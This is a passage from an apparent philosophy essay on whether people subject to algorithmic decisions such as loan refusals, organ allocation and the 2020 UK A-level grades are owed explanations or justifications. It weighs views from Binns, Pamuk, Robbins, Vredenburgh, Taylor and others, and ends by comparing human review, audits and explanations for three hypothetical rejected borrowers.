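Another approach is to require the decision maker to defend the decision by public standards. Binns points out that accountability may become an empty ritual if the lender's own standards count, while anyone can reject any decision if the applicant's do. He uses the idea of public reason, which holds that people should justify the rules they impose on each other by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. A bank could cite its error rates or its precautions against discrimination, but not divine providence. Binns suggests that the justification may fail by default if the bank can say only that a neural network produced the decision. Requiring a public justification can therefore mean requiring an explanation.

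Pamuk objects that Binns's approach makes citizens passive recipients of justifications. On Pamuk's view, officials should publicly defend what they want a system to achieve, what they train it to predict, and who gains or loses from it. Citizens should then judge the system by standards they set through politics.

Pamuk's best example is from 2020, when the UK cancelled its A-level exams, on which many university places depend, because of the pandemic. An algorithm calculated grades from teachers' predictions and rankings, students' past exam results and each school's earlier grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall grade distribution close to earlier years'. As the public came to understand how these aims had produced the results, people protested,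 and two senior officials left their posts. The government replaced the calculated grades with teachers' estimates where those were higher. Pamuk notes that the algorithm was legal.

Students got better grades without individual explanations of their original grades. But the public knew that a strong student could lose marks because of how earlier students at the same school had done. This general explanation was easier to find than it would be for many classifiers, because the algorithm did not use machine learning.

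Babic, Cohen and Savulescu separate justification from explanation more sharply. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeals judge asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what went on in the trial judge's mind. They think people subject to an algorithm's decisions should likewise be given normative reasons. If a patient asks why he is so low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital should cite his need, his chances of a successful transplant and fairness to others. They conclude that people can trust a reliable, justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

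Babic and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to leave explanations out. In one, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. They say that whether this discredits the policy depends on why it happens. White patients may be sicker, or Black patients' illness may be harder to identify. To judge the policy, somebody has to find out which is true, and the answer will explain the outcome even if it doesn't include the model's formula.

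In another example, an otherwise fair organ-allocation algorithm reduces a patient's chances of getting an organ if they drive a red sports car. Babic and colleagues use it to show that understanding a system can lower people's trust in it. That is true, but the lower trust is deserved, and the patients it affects would be better off knowing about the rule.

The same thing can happen at lender A. It might justify our applicant's rejection by citing her income of $40,000 and her card debt, which are acceptable grounds. But someone with the same income and debt who applied at noon scored 0.54 and got the loan. A reviewer who compares the two cases can see that income and debt don't explain the different outcomes, and will ask lender A what does. Lender A can only answer truthfully by citing the time of day each person applied.

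### When nobody knows which reasons are acceptable

Robbins agrees that some decisions require explanations and concludes that opaque models shouldn't make those decisions. On this view, the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Parents expect a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Robbins sees no need to explain why a classifier flagged a card payment as possible fraud, because the customer can simply confirm the payment. The same goes for an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators. Refusing somebody a loan does require an explanation, because it can seriously harm them.

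Robbins argues that explaining the opaque model afterwards doesn't help, because an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable. If lender A knows them, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. Otherwise, it can't tell whether an explanation justifies the rejection, and it shouldn't let the model decide.

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to use only college grades and test scores, then use an algorithm to find the best way to combine them. This is a good defence of machine learning, but not necessarily of opaque models, since an interpretable model could also learn the weights. Robbins's argument has another gap, because people can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good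 ones. Lender A's managers may disagree about whether time in a job should matter and still all agree that height shouldn't, so they would learn something useful from an explanation that mentioned height.

Robbins also thinks the explanation should mainly go to the person using the algorithm, because an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her can't judge whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. But Aisha needed to see the figure her bank used because she could tell it was wrong without evaluating the bank's cutoff.

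### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Lender A's loan officer is also a black box. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that calls for transparent algorithms risk setting a double standard for machines and people. We accept a reason like "your debts are too high" from an officer without asking how his brain works, although people often don't know what really led to their decisions. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about judges, who may not know their own true reasons.

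Someone who accepts all this can still want an explanation from lender A. The officer says which facts counted without describing his brain, and the applicant can ask him why they should count or point to someone he treated differently. She can ask the same about the model without asking to see its parameters. The objection is a good argument against demanding a full account of the computation, which few applicants could use anyway.

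People also care about hidden motives when they have grounds for suspicion. Babic and colleagues concede that an appeals judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Someone who suspects an officer of turning down women won't be satisfied just because each rejection letter sounds reasonable.

There are also reasons to ask more of a model than of a human officer. Lazar argues that computational systems concentrate power. Influencing bail decisions across many American jurisdictions once required legislation or the courts, but the head of the company behind COMPAS can now do it by instructing its engineers. An officer's prejudice against night-shift workers affects the people who come to his desk, while the same bias in a model affects every applicant. A model is also easier to test, because Lender A can run it again with only the hour changed but can't make an officer forget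 an application and read it afresh.

The double-standard objection is more damaging to human re-decision. An officer who never sees the 0.46 may still count night work against our applicant, as the model does, but cite income as the reason. If we can't rely on his stated reasons, we need to compare his decisions too.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Someone could get the right outcome through any of these methods without learning what went wrong. Whether that matters depends on what explanations are for. Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have paid much less attention to why people should have a right to an explanation than to what an explanation is.

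Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. Vredenburgh argues that this ability is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid, and that opacity seriously threatens it. To protect it, people need explanations of the rules that decided their case and of what is supposed to justify those rules. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to these explanations, because the interest is weighty and institutions can provide them without too great a burden.

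Our applicant would have a right to learn both that the hour she applied lowered her score and why lender A thinks it should. She could use this to contest the rejection or apply at noon next time. The argument allows that mistakes might be corrected without explanations. An excellent auditor might correct all of lender A's errors, but applicants would then depend entirely on the auditor and couldn't speak up for themselves.

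Rubel and colleagues similarly argue that withholding information can wrong people, beyond any material harm, because they need it to understand their situation and act on their values. Lazar argues that members of a political community must be able to tell whether those who exercise power over them do so legitimately and with proper authority, which they can't do if the power is secret. So a lender might owe the public an explanation even if all its applicants were content.

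Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. A right must be important enough to justify the burdens it imposes, and Taylor raises three problems.

The first claim, that it may be impossible to find out which factors made a difference in a complex system, seems too pessimistic about single factors. Anyone who can run the model can change one input and see whether the decision changes. Finding every factor that matters is harder, as is describing them in the detail a person needs. In Taylor's example, a bank truthfully tells someone that she lacks a long loan history. She can't judge whether the decision is fair unless she knows whether a long history counts because it is evidence of responsible borrowing or merely because rich people tend to have one.

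Taylor's second problem is that people often want reasons that justify a decision, and an automated system may have none. One answer is that the people who chose the target and the features do have reasons. Taylor replies that companies often keep these secret, but a right to explanation could change that. Nobody chose the night penalty, which the classifier learned from faulty labels, but once somebody has pointed it out, lender A can still be expected to justify keeping it.

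The third problem is that the right would be burdensome, requiring far more openness than anyone ever expected of bank managers. Taylor acknowledges that this isn't an objection in itself, though it means the case for the right must be very strong. At least a modest version seems workable, because American law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Vredenburgh's version would be more burdensome because it includes a justification of the rule.

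Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or leads to racist judicial policies, that is reason enough to act, regardless of how the system works internally. But Taylor admits that it's unclear how well this approach would serve the purposes explanations were meant to serve. It seems weakest on autonomy, because our applicant couldn't learn from statistics about rejected night-shift workers that she could have applied at noon.

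In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also accept that explanations can be important, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Some cases in this debate fit that description. Aisha could get her mortgage decision corrected without learning how the model worked, and an explanation of one patient's health-risk score wouldn't have shown that cost was a poor measure of illness.

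Such cases are a reason not to explain every decision fully to everybody. They are a weaker objection to a right to an explanation that people can invoke when a decision seriously affects them, because nobody can know in advance which cases will need one. If our applicant had to prove she needed an explanation before getting one, she would first have to discover the night rule.

Pamuk worries instead that explanations may make people more dependent on a system. Suppose a child-protection agency told parents which changes would lower their risk score enough for them to keep their child. The parents would feel forced to comply, even if the advice were to move house and made no sense to them. This is a strong objection to giving people only counterfactuals. The right Vredenburgh proposes would also give the parents the agency's justification for its rule, which they could dispute. But Pamuk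 is right that parents may achieve nothing by disputing it one at a time.

### Three errors and three ways to correct them

Suppose three lenders, all with a threshold of 0.50, each reject someone who would have repaid:

- Rosa earns $50,000, but the lender recorded $40,000. Her score is 0.46 and should be 0.51.
- Omar does seasonal work, and the lender's model predicts whether borrowers will ever pay late. Of 1,000 past borrowers with seasonal jobs, 550 paid late at least once, compared with 300 of 1,000 with permanent jobs. But 850 in each group repaid in full. The model gives Omar 0.45.
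- Lena's record is accurate, and the model predicts the right thing. Of every 100 people with her features, 55 default. She is one of the other 45.

The table compares what a new human decision, an audit and an explanation of the model's decision would do for each of them.

| | New human decision | Audit of error rates | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa (wrong input) | Corrects the decision if the officer checks her income | Doesn't identify her | Reveals the error if it includes the income figure |
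| Omar (biased target) | May get him the loan, but leaves the model as it is | Finds the problem if the auditor counts unpaid loans | Shows that seasonal work counted, but probably not that the model predicts lateness |
| Lena (unlucky prediction) | Corrects the decision if she has new evidence | Counts her among the expected mistakes | Shows which facts counted, none of them wrong |

In Omar's case, an auditor who compares the scores with late payments will find them accurate for both seasonal workers and other borrowers. The auditor will see the problem only by checking unpaid loans, because seasonal workers repay just as often as everyone else. The lender could then raise all seasonal workers' scores without knowing why they were low, which would help Omar and many people who never complained. But the gap would return the next time the lender retrained the model on late payments. To prevent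 that, the lender would have to know that the model predicts late payments rather than unpaid loans.

In Lena's case, an officer needs new information that sets her apart from similar people, such as a signed contract for a better job. Reviewing the same facts is not enough, because approving all 100 people like her would produce 45 right decisions and 55 wrong ones. An explanation can help indirectly, because if Lena learns that her short time in her current job lowered her score, she has a reason to mention the contract.

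All three would probably send their lender the same complaint, that they can afford the loan. The lender can start by checking the recorded figures, which takes little effort and would settle Rosa's case. It could distinguish Omar's problem from Lena's by auditing its decisions about seasonal workers, but it would have little reason to pick that group unless it knew that seasonal work had counted against Omar.
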